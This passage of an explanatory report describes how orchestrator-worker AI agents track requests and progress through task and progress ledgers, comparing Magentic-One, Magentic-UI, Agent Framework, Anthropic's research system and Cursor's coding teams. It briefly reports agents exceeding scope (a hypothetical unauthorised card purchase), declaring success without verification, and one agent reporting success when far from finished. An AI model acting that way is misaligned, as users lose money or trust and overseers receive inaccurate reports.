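# Task ledgers and progress tracking in orchestrator-worker AI agents

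## What is a task ledger, and what problem is it meant to solve?

A task ledger is a written record that an AI agent system keeps of a job in progress. It contains the user's request, the facts known so far, any unconfirmed guesses and the plan. The system revises the ledger when the plan changes. Ledgers appear mostly in systems where one language model, the orchestrator, holds the request and divides the work among other agents, the workers. This report follows the usage in *Magentic-One* (Fourney, Bansal and colleagues, 2024), a Microsoft Research paper that describes a five-agent system of the same name.

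Because of the way agents run, an agent that works on one job for a long time can lose track of what the job was. The task ledger is meant to remedy this.

### The agent loop

A language model takes in text and produces text. It becomes an agent when a program around it, called the harness, gives it tools and calls it repeatedly. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as language models "autonomously using tools in a loop".

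*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes one such loop, that of OpenAI's coding agent Codex CLI. The harness first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. The model then generates a reply, which contains either a tool call, such as a command to run or a phrase to search for, or a message to the user. If the reply contains a tool call, the harness runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and sends it all back to the model. This repeats until the model writes a message to the user, which ends the turn. Nothing in the basic loop checks whether the work is finished.

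Because Codex sends the full history with every call, the prompt grows at each step. Suppose the first prompt has 1,000 tokens and each step adds 500. The hundredth call then carries 50,500 tokens, and the hundred calls carry about 2.6 million in total. In general, with a starting prompt of *a* tokens and *k* new tokens per step, the *n*th call carries *a* + (*n* − 1)*k* tokens and the total is *na* + *kn*(*n* − 1)/2. The total grows with the square of the number of steps, and Bolin acknowledges this quadratic growth in the data sent. Caching lowers the bill because the provider can reuse its earlier computation for any unchanged prefix of the prompt.

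Caching does not help with the other limit, the context window, which is the maximum number of tokens a model can handle in one call, input and output together. An agent that makes hundreds of tool calls can fill it, and quality suffers before then. Anthropic describes "context rot", in which the model recalls information from the window less accurately as the number of tokens in it rises. This happens partly because the model's architecture relates every token to every other, so *n* tokens make *n*² pairs, and because training includes fewer long texts than short ones. The decline is gradual, and some models show less of it than others.

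The usual response is compaction, in which the harness has the model summarise the conversation as it nears the context limit, then starts again from the summary. This frees space but loses detail that may matter fifty steps later. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* points out that it is hard to know which tokens future steps will need, and that a harness can recover what it removed only if it stored a copy elsewhere.

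### How a long run goes wrong

Three failures follow fairly directly from this design. One is that the agent can lose track of the request, because the user's words sit at the start of a text that keeps getting longer, or survive only in a summary that kept the main aim but dropped a condition. Work that spans several sessions has a more basic form of this problem, since each new session begins with no memory of the earlier ones, according to Anthropic engineers quoted by VentureBeat.

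The agent can also repeat itself. If a search result is no longer in the context window, the model has no evidence that it ran the search, so running it again looks sensible. Magentic-One's orchestrator checks for repetition at every step.

The agent can also stop early. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrapped up tasks prematurely as it approached its context limit, and added resets to the harness to prevent this. The later Claude Opus 4.5 no longer did this, and the engineers wrote that the resets had become "dead weight". A ledger is also part of the harness, designed around the weaknesses of the models available at the time, so a benefit measured with a 2024 model may have since shrunk or disappeared.

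The general problem has persisted even after that symptom disappeared. In a March 2026 post on harness design for long-running applications, Anthropic reported that on more complex tasks the agent "still tends to go off the rails over time".

### Orchestrators, workers and the two ledgers

Fourney and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for a survey of last month's AI safety papers with a short set of slides. A single-loop agent, in which one model plans, acts and judges its own progress in one growing context, does all of this in sequence. Search results, the text of every PDF, the slide code and its error messages all pile up in the same context window as the request.

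In an orchestrator-worker system, the orchestrator breaks the job into parts. It sends one worker to search the web and download papers, another to read the files, a third to write the code that makes the slides, and a fourth to run that code. Workers can process much of the material themselves and return only a summary. Anthropic says one of its subagents, its word for workers, may use tens of thousands of tokens exploring and return a summary of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens.

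Dividing the work among agents reduces how much each context window has to hold, but it makes the system depend on the orchestrator. The worker reading PDFs may have no information about the slides. Only the orchestrator has the whole request, and its context fills up too, with reports from the workers instead of raw pages. Magentic-One therefore has the orchestrator keep written notes in two places.

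The task ledger holds information that should stay fairly stable: facts given or verified, facts to look up, facts to work out, educated guesses, and a step-by-step plan. In the example, it would record that the user wants papers from last month only, that the list of papers is still to be found, and that slides come last. The orchestrator rewrites the progress ledger at every step, recording whether the request is satisfied, whether the team is repeating itself, whether it is moving forward, which agent acts next, and what that agent should do.

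An agent can keep notes without an orchestrator. Codex works in a single loop but has a built-in tool that the model uses to update a plan. Anthropic describes an agent playing Pokémon that kept tallies over thousands of steps, such as how long it had been training in one place and how many levels it had gained towards its target, and read them back after its context was reset. A system can also divide work among agents without a progress ledger. Orchestrators and ledgers are so often used together that it is easy to credit one with the effects of the other. A system that uses both may do better than a single-loop agent because its workers have clean contexts, with the ledger adding little.

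### Failing, drifting and overstepping

Goal drift occurs when an agent's actions gradually depart from the objective it was given. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) describes one way this happens, in which an agent mistakes an instrumental goal for the real one. An instrumental goal serves the true objective but is distinct from it, as a thorough literature review serves a research project. In the paper's experiments, recent models mostly resisted drift until they took over a history in which a weaker model had already drifted.

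Drift, failure and exceeding the scope the user allowed are three different problems. In the survey example, the agent fails if the downloads break and the slides cover only half the papers, even though it pursued the right objective throughout. It drifts if it finds last month's papers too few, adds the month before, then the year before, and ends with an annotated catalogue of the whole field. Each step was reasonable on its own, but the user didn't ask for a catalogue. The agent exceeds its scope if it pursues the right objective and delivers exactly the slides the user wanted, but uses the user's card without authorisation to buy access to a paywalled journal.

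These three problems can occur in any combination, and fixing one doesn't necessarily fix the others. A record that keeps the request in view might well prevent the annotated catalogue. It would prevent the purchase only if someone had written the spending limit into it, and Fourney and colleagues don't include a separate entry for permissions when they list their task ledger's contents.

### Five questions for any design

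Systems that keep records of this sort go by many names, and the names hide large differences. Five questions bring them out.

1. What does the record contain? It may hold the user's exact words, a paraphrase, a plan, a list of finished items, or some mixture of these.
2. Who writes it? The orchestrator may, or the workers, or the harness itself without any model involved.
3. Who reads it, and when? A record that enters the prompt at every step has more chances to correct the agent than a file the agent may or may not open.
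4. What can it trigger? In some designs an entry can force a new plan or end the run. In others it is only text, and the model remains free to ignore it.
5. Does anyone check the entries? If the agent that did the work also marks it as done, the record inherits that agent's mistakes.

A notes file of the kind Anthropic recommends does only modestly on these questions, because the working model both writes and reads it, and the file triggers nothing by itself. Magentic-One's progress ledger does better on the fourth question, since repeated entries reporting no progress force the orchestrator to plan again. It is weaker on the fifth, because the orchestrator that directs the work also judges whether it is complete. Anthropic's March 2026 harness gives that judgement to a separate evaluator agent. InfoQ (2026), reporting on the design, added that human oversight remains important for calibrating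 such an evaluator at the start.

### The benchmarks

Much of the evidence on ledgers comes from three sets of test tasks.

GAIA (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark of questions that people find simple but tedious, such as the enrolment figure of a particular clinical trial. Answering them takes several steps of browsing, reading files or calculating. Fourney and colleagues count 465 questions (the original paper gives 466) at three levels of difficulty, with 165 in an open validation set and 300 in a test set with hidden answers. A program compares the agent's short answer with the single correct one.

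*AssistantBench* (2024) has 214 tasks, 33 of which form the open validation set. The tasks are based on web searches that people had recently needed to do and that took them some minutes, such as finding a nearby gym with a suitable class schedule. The answers are short and checkable, and nearly correct ones get partial credit.

*WebArena* (2023) tests agents on 812 tasks using working imitation websites, including a shop, a forum and a map service, which researchers can host themselves. Its scoring scripts can check both the agent's answer and the site's final state. The best GPT-4 agent of 2023 completed 14.41% of the tasks, compared with 78.24% for people.

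All three measure whether the task was completed correctly, but not whether the agent drifted or overstepped along the way. An agent could spend an hour on a tangent, or change files it wasn't supposed to touch, and still get full marks on GAIA for a correct final answer.

GAIA scores have also risen so much that old results need to be read with care. In 2023, people scored 92% and GPT-4 with plugins scored 15%. As of October 2024, the highest leaderboard entry that Fourney and colleagues listed was 40.53%. A test-set entry on the *GAIA Leaderboard* dated 3 June 2026, from a system combining several models, scored 93.36% overall and 87.76% on the hardest level. The maintainers have closed the leaderboard for the validation set as "no longer informative". *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) points out that the validation set's answers are public, so an agent with web search could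 find them.

Princeton University's reliability page for the benchmark, *Benchmark: GAIA*, showed a lower best accuracy of 79.2% in June 2026. For the earlier *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), Princeton researchers ran 14 models in two harnesses on the validation questions. In the project's online table, *GAIA Benchmark*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet on its high reasoning setting scored 64.24% in one harness and 35.76% in the other. These are single runs, but a 28-point gap with the same model is hard to attribute to chance. It shows how much a harness can matter, but not which part of the harness was responsible. A high leaderboard position therefore cannot establish that a ledger helps. Establishing that requires an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a system, leaves the rest unchanged and measures the effect.

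### Three claims

Advocates of ledgers can mean several things when they say that ledgers work, and each needs its own evidence.

One claim is that a ledger raises task completion. This is plausible because an orchestrator that checks at every step whether the team is stuck can abandon a failing approach sooner. Benchmarks can test the claim directly if the comparison removes the ledger and changes little else.

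Another claim is that a ledger keeps the agent on the user's objective over a long run. This works if the ledger records the request accurately, because the agent is reminded of the objective each time it reads the record. But if the orchestrator has paraphrased the request badly, or rewrites it along with the plan, each reading reinforces the error. Completion scores on short questions would hardly reveal this problem.

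The last claim is that a ledger is worth its overhead. Filling in a progress ledger takes extra tokens at every step. If the system rewrites the ledger near the top of the prompt, it also loses the benefit of the caching that Bolin describes for everything after the change, which has to be recomputed. Using more agents also creates more chances for coordination errors, such as two workers doing the same search or one reporting that it finished a task it never did. Even if the other two claims hold, a system with a ledger could still perform worse than a single-loop agent given the same budget.

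## How do Magentic-One's two ledgers work?

Magentic-One runs two loops, one inside the other. In the outer loop, the orchestrator writes the task ledger. In the inner loop, it fills in a progress ledger, sends one instruction to one worker and reads the reply. The inner loop repeats until the orchestrator judges the request satisfied or the run reaches a limit on time or attempts. If the team stalls for too long, the orchestrator goes back to the outer loop and plans again.

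The orchestrator directs four workers. WebSurfer operates a web browser, FileSurfer opens local documents in a read-only viewer, Coder writes programs, and ComputerTerminal runs them. ComputerTerminal has no language model and only executes the code or command it receives.

WebSurfer carries out each of the orchestrator's instructions as a single action, such as following a link, typing into a box or scrolling, then reports back with a screenshot and a written description of the page. Fourney and colleagues compare this to telephone technical support, where the person giving advice cannot touch the machine. WebSurfer can also answer a question about a whole document in one step, so the orchestrator doesn't have to request one scroll after another.

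### The outer loop: facts first, then a plan

When a request arrives, the orchestrator fills in the task ledger's four lists before it plans: given or verified facts, facts to look up, facts to derive by running a program or by reasoning, and educated guesses. The ledger includes guesses because a language model can often produce relevant information from its training, but that information may be wrong. If it were recorded as fact, every later step could build on the error, so the orchestrator lists it as a guess, which the team can still use if it gets stuck or runs out of time. The orchestrator revises the guesses in later passes through the outer loop, as new information comes in.

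The orchestrator then writes the plan, using the four lists and a short description of each worker. The plan is a sequence of steps in ordinary language, each assigned to a worker.

In *Issue with Magentic-One*, GitHub user blockchainmiles (2024) asked about a technical fault and reposted a November 2024 log of a request for the day's date and the current weather in Paris. The orchestrator's opening text repeated the request word for word, then listed the team, the four kinds of facts and a two-step plan. It left the list of guesses empty, on the grounds that the team should look the information up.

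One short run is weak evidence about performance, but the format matters for whether a ledger keeps an agent on its objective. In that run, the user's exact words appeared beside the orchestrator's interpretation of them, so a misreading in the plan would not have erased the original request.

The two loops don't have to use the same model. Fourney and colleagues used GPT-4o throughout their main configuration. In another, they used o1-preview, an OpenAI model trained for longer reasoning, for the outer loop and Coder. The score on GAIA's test questions rose from 32.33% to 38.00%. Better task ledgers may have contributed, but Coder's model also changed, and each score has a margin of error of more than five points.

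### The inner loop: five questions

At every step of the inner loop, the orchestrator reads the task ledger and the current conversation, then answers the progress ledger's five questions: whether the request is satisfied, whether the team is looping, whether it is making progress, who acts next, and with what instruction. In the Paris log, the orchestrator wrote a short reason before each answer, which presumably makes the model consider the evidence before it answers. The reason isn't always relevant, however. In that run's second progress ledger, the orchestrator explained that the team was not in a loop because it had successfully retrieved the information, which has no bearing on whether it was repeating itself.

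The harness ends the loop if the answers indicate that the request is satisfied. If it isn't, and the team is making progress without repeating itself, the harness sends the chosen worker its instruction. If the answers indicate that the team is looping or not making progress, the harness adds one to the stall counter.

The harness checks the form of the ledger but not whether its entries are true. In AutoGen, the open-source framework on which Microsoft released Magentic-One, the harness raises an error if the ledger lacks a required entry or names an invalid worker. In the Paris run, the orchestrator declared the request satisfied after a single search, relying on text that WebSurfer had read from a results page. That was reasonable for a weather request, but being able to declare success without further checks is a weakness on harder tasks. Fourney and colleagues found that insufficient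 verification was the second most common problem in Magentic-One's logs.

### The stall counter and the new plan

The stall counter allows the team a few stalled steps before it has to abandon a plan. The limit in the 2024 experiments was 2, so the team could continue after one or two stalled steps, but a third sent the orchestrator back to the outer loop. Because WebSurfer performs one action per instruction, three fruitless clicks could be enough to trigger that return.

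Before it plans again, the orchestrator writes a reflection on what may have gone wrong, what it learned and what it might do differently. It updates the facts and guesses and revises the plan. The harness then makes all the agents clear their contexts and reset their states, and the inner loop starts again.

Clearing the contexts removes the record of failed attempts, which might otherwise lead a worker to repeat them. It also removes useful findings, which a worker can then use only if the orchestrator has copied them into the task ledger or repeats them in an instruction. The reflection is therefore a kind of compaction, with the same risk of leaving out a detail that matters later.

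Fourney and colleagues specify when the counter goes up, but not what happens to it after a good step. They describe it as tracking how long the team has been stuck, which suggests that progress should reset it. They also call it a limited budget for recovering from small errors, which sounds more like a running total.

The difference affects when the team gets a new plan. If bad and good steps alternate, starting with a bad one, a count that never falls reaches three on the fifth step and forces a new plan, even though the team has moved forward twice. If each good step resets the count to zero or lowers it by one, the count never passes one and the team carries on. Those two rules lead to different results if the team has two bad steps, a good one and two more bad ones. A full reset leaves the count at two and lets the team continue, while lowering it by one brings it to three and forces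 a new plan.

AutoGen's default limit is 3, which Microsoft's *Source code for autogen_agentchat.teams._group_chat._magentic_one._magentic_one_group_chat* describes as the maximum number of stalls allowed before replanning. Read literally, this allows three stalls and forces a new plan on the fourth, one later than in the paper. If the program instead replans when the count reaches 3, it matches the paper. The file doesn't show which happens, or whether the count falls after progress, because it only passes the limit to a separate orchestrator component that does the counting. Microsoft writes that in the later Agent Framework, consecutive rounds without progress raise the counter, which suggests that it resets after a round with progress.

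### How a run ends

A run can end when the orchestrator judges that the request is satisfied, or when it reaches a limit that the developer sets. Microsoft caps an AutoGen run at 20 turns by default, and developers can change the cap or add their own stopping conditions. These caps are useful because most problems in the 2024 experiments took dozens of iterations and could cost several dollars each.

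When a run ends for any reason, the orchestrator reviews the full transcript and the ledger and reports either a final answer or its best guess. On GAIA, a program marks each answer right or wrong, so a guess is never worse than a blank. But a person who is going to act on the answer would want to know which parts the team confirmed and which came from the list of guesses.

### A worked example

One AssistantBench task is to find the supermarkets within two blocks of Chicago's Lincoln Park that sell a ready-to-eat salad for less than $15. Fourney and colleagues explain that an agent has to find the supermarkets on an online map and then check each one's website. The run below, including its shops and all its entries, is invented, but it uses the paper's stall limit of 2.

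The orchestrator's task ledger might begin like this:

| Part of the task ledger | Entry |
|---|---|
| Request | The user's question, word for word |
| Given or verified facts | The shop must be a supermarket within two blocks of Lincoln Park, Chicago. The salad must be ready to eat and cost less than $15. |
| Facts to look up | Supermarkets near the park, their addresses, and their salads and prices |
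| Facts to derive | Which addresses lie within two blocks of the park |
| Educated guesses | "Lincoln Park" probably means the park and not the neighbourhood of the same name. Most large supermarkets probably sell a salad for under $15. |
| Plan | 1. WebSurfer finds supermarkets near the park on a map. 2. WebSurfer checks the salads on each shop's website, starting with Market A. 3. The orchestrator lists the shops that qualify. |

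Based on the first progress ledger, the orchestrator sends WebSurfer to the map, where it finds Markets A, B and C. The orchestrator then fills in the second progress ledger and sends WebSurfer to Market A's website. There, a pop-up window for entering a delivery address hides the prices.

In the third ledger the orchestrator records no progress, so the counter goes to 1, and it tells WebSurfer to close the window. The window comes back. The fourth ledger brings the counter to 2, which is the limit but doesn't exceed it, so the team gets another try. WebSurfer reloads the page and meets the same window again. Here are the second and fifth ledgers side by side:

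| Question | Second progress ledger | Fifth progress ledger |
|---|---|---|
| Is the request satisfied? | No. The team has three shops but no prices. | No. The team still has no prices. |
| Is the team looping? | No. This is the first visit to a shop's website. | Yes. The same window has blocked WebSurfer three times. |
| Is the team making progress? | Yes. The map gave three shops within two blocks. | No. The last three steps produced nothing new. |
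| Who acts next? | WebSurfer | WebSurfer |
| What instruction? | Open Market A's website and find its ready-to-eat salads. | Close the window and look for the salad page. |
| Stall counter afterwards | 0 | 3 |

The counter has passed 2, so the orchestrator leaves the inner loop without sending WebSurfer the fifth ledger's instruction. It reflects and notes that Market A's website hides prices from visitors who haven't entered an address. It adds the three shops to the verified facts and writes a new plan to start with Markets B and C and then look for Market A's prices on a grocery delivery site.

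WebSurfer begins the new plan without the map results in its context. If the orchestrator had copied only Markets A and B into the ledger, the team could check both, treat the request as satisfied, and return an answer without Market C. The error would be hard to notice from the ledger alone because every item in it would look complete.

Suppose instead that time runs out after the team has confirmed an $11 salad at Market B and found none at Market C. The system's rules allow the orchestrator either to answer "Market B", which it has evidence for, or to add Market A based on its guess that most large supermarkets qualify.

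### Why the plan is only a hint

The orchestrator could have sent WebSurfer to Market B in the third ledger, instead of trying Market A again, without revising the plan, since neither the orchestrator nor the workers have to follow the plan exactly. Fourney and colleagues compare the plan to chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning step by step before it answers. The plan influences what the model writes next because it is in the prompt, but no program enforces it.

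It makes sense that the plan isn't binding, because the orchestrator writes the first version before it has seen any web pages. A plan that the system had to follow would fail at the first unexpected pop-up, or would need a full revision each time. Fourney and colleagues also consider stricter designs, such as turning the plan into a program that the orchestrator executes, and looser ones, in which each agent decides for itself who acts next. They leave open which kind of control suits which tasks.

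Because of this flexibility, the plan can't do much to prevent drift. None of the five questions is about whether the next instruction belongs to the plan or serves the request. The orchestrator does compare the work with the request when it answers the first question, but only to decide whether the job is finished, not whether it has changed.

The stall counter has a similar limitation, since it can detect that a team is stuck but not that it is working on the wrong thing. In the earlier example of surveying last month's papers, an agent that started adding papers from previous years would find something new at every step. The orchestrator could correctly record that the team was making progress and wasn't repeating itself, and the counter would stay at zero. The only protection comes from the request and the facts in the task ledger, which the orchestrator reads each time it fills in the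 progress ledger.

### Magentic-UI: plans that the user approves

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source research prototype that adapts Magentic-One's team of agents and treats the user as a special member of that team. The prototype gives the plan a more important role than it has in Magentic-One and lets the user change it.

If the request is unclear, the orchestrator first asks the user a question. It then writes a plan as a list of steps in ordinary language and shows it in an editor. The user can edit the steps directly or ask for changes in a message. Execution starts only when the user presses a button or types "accept".

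The main argument for this is that correcting a misunderstanding at the start wastes much less time than discovering it at the end of a run, which may last from a few minutes to several hours. The user may also know things that the agent doesn't. Mozannar and colleagues give the example of someone who wants a charger for a Surface laptop. The agent might reasonably plan to look on Amazon, but a user who knows that only Microsoft's own site officially sells the charger can change that step. In the Lincoln Park example, a user who meant the neighbourhood could say so before WebSurfer opened the map.

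Magentic-UI also uses the approved plan to measure progress. It groups the agents' actions under the plan step they belong to, and a progress bar shows how many steps the team has completed. This is easier for a person to follow than a stream of clicks. But the bar only tracks steps in the plan, so if the plan omits the $15 limit, the bar can fill up even when the answer includes a $20 salad.

Departing from the plan is ordinary behaviour in Magentic-One, but it can be a problem once a user has approved the plan. Mozannar and colleagues list such deviations among the obstacles that can arise during a run, and they let the user pause the work, adjust the remaining steps or take over the browser. The user can therefore judge the work alongside the orchestrator, at least while watching. Mozannar and colleagues also let users run several tasks at once, but acknowledge that users' ability to oversee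 all those agents is the main limit.

The orchestrator can also hand a step to the user. It has a short description of the user, like those it has for the other agents, with an instruction to ask the user for help or clarification only after the other agents have failed. The designers chose this wording through informal testing. They had no data on when an interruption is worthwhile, so there is little reason to think the instruction strikes the best balance between interrupting the user and continuing without help.

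Magentic-UI has a separate approval mechanism for high-stakes actions. In the paper's example of an employee booking a shuttle to work, Magentic-UI asks the employee to enter payment details and approve the booking. This guards against overstepping, which plan approval alone doesn't prevent, because a plan to "book the shuttle" doesn't set a spending limit. Magentic-UI also lets the user save a successful plan and run it again, whereas Magentic-One discards what it learned when a task ends.

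### Microsoft Agent Framework: the ledgers as a product

The original version of Magentic-One's orchestrator ran directly on AutoGen's core library. Microsoft then rebuilt it so that developers could use it to direct any agents written for AutoGen's higher-level interface, including their own. One example in the user guide by Fourney and colleagues gives the orchestrator a single assistant, so it uses the ledgers without dividing work among several workers.

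AutoGen's README now describes the framework as community-managed and directs new projects to Microsoft Agent Framework. Microsoft's *Agent Framework’s Orchestration Patterns Reach 1.0* (2026) announced that the new framework's orchestration layer reached version 1.0 in Python and .NET in July 2026. Magentic orchestration is one of five patterns in that release, alongside sequential, concurrent, group chat and handoff.

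The orchestrator, which Microsoft now calls the manager, works much as it did in 2024. It writes a plan, fills in a progress ledger with the same five items each round and replans after too many stalls. The standard manager uses the original paper's prompts unless developers substitute their own. Researchers wrote those prompts for GPT-4o, but one of Microsoft's code samples uses a newer model, GPT-5.4 mini, by default.

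Developers can set three limits:

- **Rounds:** how many times the manager may call on a worker in total. The sample code allows 10.
- **Stalls:** how many consecutive rounds may pass without progress before the manager plans again. The sample code allows 3.
- **Resets:** how many times the manager may start over with a new plan. The sample code allows 2.

The limits on rounds, stalls and resets interact. Suppose no round makes progress, each new plan sets the stall counter back to zero, and the round count keeps running. Exceeding three stalls takes four rounds, so the manager replans after the fourth round and again after the eighth. The run then ends at the tenth round, two rounds into the third plan, so raising only the limit on resets would not extend it.

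The amount of work in a round also depends on the worker. Magentic-One's WebSurfer performs one browser action and reports back, while a worker that runs its own loop of tool calls might make twenty searches before it replies. Three stalled rounds would waste three browser actions with WebSurfer but perhaps sixty searches with the other worker, so a stall limit that worked in the 2024 experiments may not suit another team of agents.

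Agent Framework also offers plan review, a simpler version of what Magentic-UI does. The workflow pauses and shows the user the proposed plan, which the user can approve or send back with comments. If the manager made a new plan because of a stall, the user also sees the current progress ledger and can judge whether the manager has understood what went wrong. Plan review is off by default in Python but on by default in .NET.

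The framework emits each new plan and each progress ledger as a separate event, so another program can record or inspect them during the run. A developer could use these events to check the manager's claims independently, but the standard manager still judges for itself whether the team is making progress and whether the request is satisfied.

Version 1.0 means that the programming interface is stable, but it doesn't guarantee results. Microsoft says in its documentation that developers can now supply their own specialised agents, but that nobody has tested how well the orchestration performs outside the original Magentic-One design. An earlier version of the page, from before the pattern supported C#, included the same note. The 31% drop that Fourney and colleagues measured when they removed the ledgers therefore applies to GPT-4o with the four workers of 2024, and a developer who changes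 the model, the workers and the limits can't assume a similar benefit.

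## How do Anthropic's research system and coding-agent teams keep track of the goal?

Magentic-One's orchestrator reviews progress after every instruction it gives. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a system that keeps a much simpler record. This system runs Claude's Research feature, which answers open-ended questions by searching the web and connected sources such as Google Workspace. Its orchestrator saves a plan, sends out workers and evaluates their results. Teams of coding agents have a harder problem because many workers may change the same files at once. Their developers have tried several ways of dividing the tasks.

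### A saved plan and rounds of workers

Anthropic calls the orchestrator the lead agent. When a question arrives, the lead agent first plans its approach in extended thinking, a scratchpad that the model writes before it acts. It assesses how complex the question is, then decides which tools to use, how many workers to use and what each one should do. It then saves the plan to a memory outside the context window, because the system truncates the context if it grows past 200,000 tokens, and the plan could be lost.

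The orchestrator next starts three to five workers in parallel. The published prompts, which Willison quotes in his weblog post *Anthropic* (2025), typically set the starting number at three. Each worker searches in its own context window, using several tools at once. The prompts include instructions for the worker to repeatedly review what it has gathered and what it still needs, then choose the next search. This review resembles the progress question in Magentic-One's ledger, but it covers only the worker's own subtask, and no program acts on the result.

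The orchestrator waits for every worker in the round to finish. Until then, it can't correct a worker that has gone the wrong way, the workers can't coordinate with one another, and one slow search can delay the whole system. Anthropic accepted these drawbacks because waiting simplifies coordination. Running the workers and their tools in parallel still cut research time by up to 90% on complex questions.

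Once the workers have reported back, the orchestrator combines their findings and decides whether it needs more research. If so, it can start more workers or change its strategy. Otherwise, the system passes the findings to a citation agent, which matches the claims in the report to specific places in the source documents so readers can check them. The citation agent doesn't judge whether the report answers the user's question. The orchestrator makes that judgement about its own work, as it does in Magentic-One.

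Anthropic describes a saved plan but no progress ledger or stall counter. Like an ordinary notes file, the plan doesn't trigger any action by itself. Anthropic also doesn't specify whether the orchestrator saves the user's exact words with the plan, so a misreading of the request could remain in the plan after the original wording is lost.

A progress ledger would probably add less to Anthropic's Research system than it does to Magentic-One, whose orchestrator may have to judge progress after a single browser action. The Research orchestrator receives a few finished reports per round and can judge progress once per round.

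### The delegation brief

Because the orchestrator can't intervene during a round, much depends on the instructions it gives at the start. At first, Anthropic let it write short instructions, such as "research the semiconductor shortage". In one case, a worker investigated the 2021 car chip crisis, while two others both researched 2025 supply chains. All three had interpreted the instruction reasonably, but it didn't specify how to divide the subject between them.

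The orchestrator now writes each worker a delegation brief with four parts: an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear task boundaries. Teaching slides from UT Austin apply these parts to a small job, finding out why a website shows an outdated schedule:

| Part of the brief | Example |
|---|---|
| Objective | Find the cause of the outdated schedule PDF. |
| Output format | Return the cause, the file and line that prove it, and one minimal fix. Don't edit any files. |
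| Tools and sources | Search and read files in two named folders, and inspect how the site's build depends on them. |
| Boundaries | Don't search the entire home directory or redesign the build system. Stop after one testable cause or 12 minutes. |

In the semiconductor case, the orchestrator could have set boundaries by assigning the 2021 crisis to one worker and splitting the 2025 supply chains by region between the other two. It has to draw those boundaries well. A worker that sees only its brief can't tell whether another worker has the same assignment or whether the orchestrator left out one of the user's conditions. The brief therefore keeps a worker on its subtask, but how well that subtask serves the user's objective depends on the orchestrator.

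### Rules for how much effort to spend

In early versions, the orchestrator started as many as 50 workers for a simple question. Agents searched endlessly for sources that didn't exist, and distracted one another with too many updates. They also carried on searching when they already had enough. Anthropic concluded that agents are poor judges of how much effort a question deserves, so it put explicit rules in the prompts:

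- **Simple fact-finding:** one agent making 3 to 10 tool calls.
- **A direct comparison:** two to four workers making 10 to 15 calls each, or 20 to 60 calls in total.
- **Complex research:** more than ten workers with clearly divided responsibilities.

These rules partly serve the same purpose as a stall counter, but they limit the amount of work regardless of its results. If a worker with a budget of ten searches finds nothing in the first eight, it can still make two more, whereas Magentic-One's limit of 2 would have forced a new plan after the third. A budget can also stop a worker that is finding something new with every search. Neither kind of limit detects a worker that is making steady progress with bad material. Anthropic's human testers found that early agents chose content farms (websites written to rank highly in search engines) over academic PDFs and personal blogs. Adding guidance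 on source quality to the prompts helped correct this.

### What the 90.2% gain measured

On an internal set of research tasks, Anthropic's multi-agent system, in which Claude Opus 4 directed workers running Claude Sonnet 4, outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2%. Sonnet 4 is the cheaper model, so stronger workers don't explain the gain. One task asked for all the board members of the companies in the S&P 500's information technology sector. The multi-agent system found the answer by dividing up the companies, while the single agent searched sequentially and failed.

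Anthropic did not publish the tasks or the two scores behind the 90.2% figure. If that figure is a relative gain, as the wording suggests, it could mean a rise from 20% to 38% of the available marks or from 45% to 86%. The models date from mid-2025, and a newer single agent might do better on the same tasks.

Even if the figure is accurate, we can't tell from it how much the saved plan contributed, because the team also had several context windows, parallel searches and written briefs. The team probably used far more tokens than a single agent too, since Anthropic's multi-agent systems typically use about 15 times as many tokens as a chat, while its single agents use about 4 times as many. The saved plan should matter mainly when the orchestrator's context passes 200,000 tokens, because in a shorter run the original plan is still in the context window. Anthropic doesn't report how many runs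 passed that limit.

A second analysis used BrowseComp, a benchmark that tests how well agents find obscure information on the web. Token use alone explained 80% of the variance in performance. Token use, the number of tool calls and the choice of model together explained 95%. Anthropic infers that multi-agent systems work mainly because they make it easier to use enough tokens on a problem.

This analysis doesn't isolate the effect of the saved plan either. If every system in it saved a plan, the plan would explain none of the variance between them, however much it helped. If only some did, the analysis could attribute part of the plan's benefit to token use, because an orchestrator that keeps its plan may work longer. To measure the effect, Anthropic would need to compare the system with and without a saved plan on questions long enough for the system to truncate the context.

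### Coding teams without an orchestrator

In June 2025, Anthropic thought most coding was a poor fit for this design, because it offers fewer parts that agents can work on independently, and agents weren't yet good at coordinating in real time. By early 2026, both Anthropic and Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, had run large teams of coding agents for a week or more. The teams differed in who could create, claim and close a task:

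| Team | Who creates and changes tasks? | Who claims them? | Who closes them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor's shared file | Any agent | Any agent | The agent that did the work |
| Cursor's planners and workers | Planners, each within its own area | Workers | The worker, by sending its planner a final report |
| Claude Code agent teams | Mainly the lead, though other members can have the same tools | A team member, or the lead by assigning the task | The team member, unless an automatic check blocks it |
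| Anthropic's C compiler team | Each agent, for itself | Any agent, by creating a lock file | The agent, by merging its work and deleting the file |

Cursor's team began with a single agent. In *Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin, an engineer at Cursor, describes asking Claude Opus 4.5 for a detailed plan for a web browser, then repeatedly telling it to continue. The model lost track of what it was doing, reported success when it was far from finished, and got stuck on complicated details. The trial was informal, but a written plan clearly wasn't enough to keep the agent on track.

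In the next attempt, several agents had equal status and coordinated through one shared file. Each agent checked what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated its status. A lock, which only one agent could hold at a time, was supposed to prevent two agents from taking the same task. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Lin reports that agents held the lock for too long, forgot to release it, failed while holding it, or changed the file without it. Even when the lock worked, agents spent most of their time waiting, and 20 agents got about as much done as two or three.

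Cursor then let every agent read the file freely and rejected an agent's edit only if another agent had changed the file since that agent last read it. This was simpler and more robust, but agents avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes, so the project kept changing without getting much closer to a working browser. The file showed which agent was doing what, but no agent was responsible for the whole browser.

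*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, by Anthropic researcher Carlini, describes a team that got much further without an orchestrator. Carlini asked 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 to write a C compiler that could compile Linux. A C compiler turns C code into instructions a computer can run. The agents worked for two weeks in nearly 2,000 sessions, each starting with an empty context.

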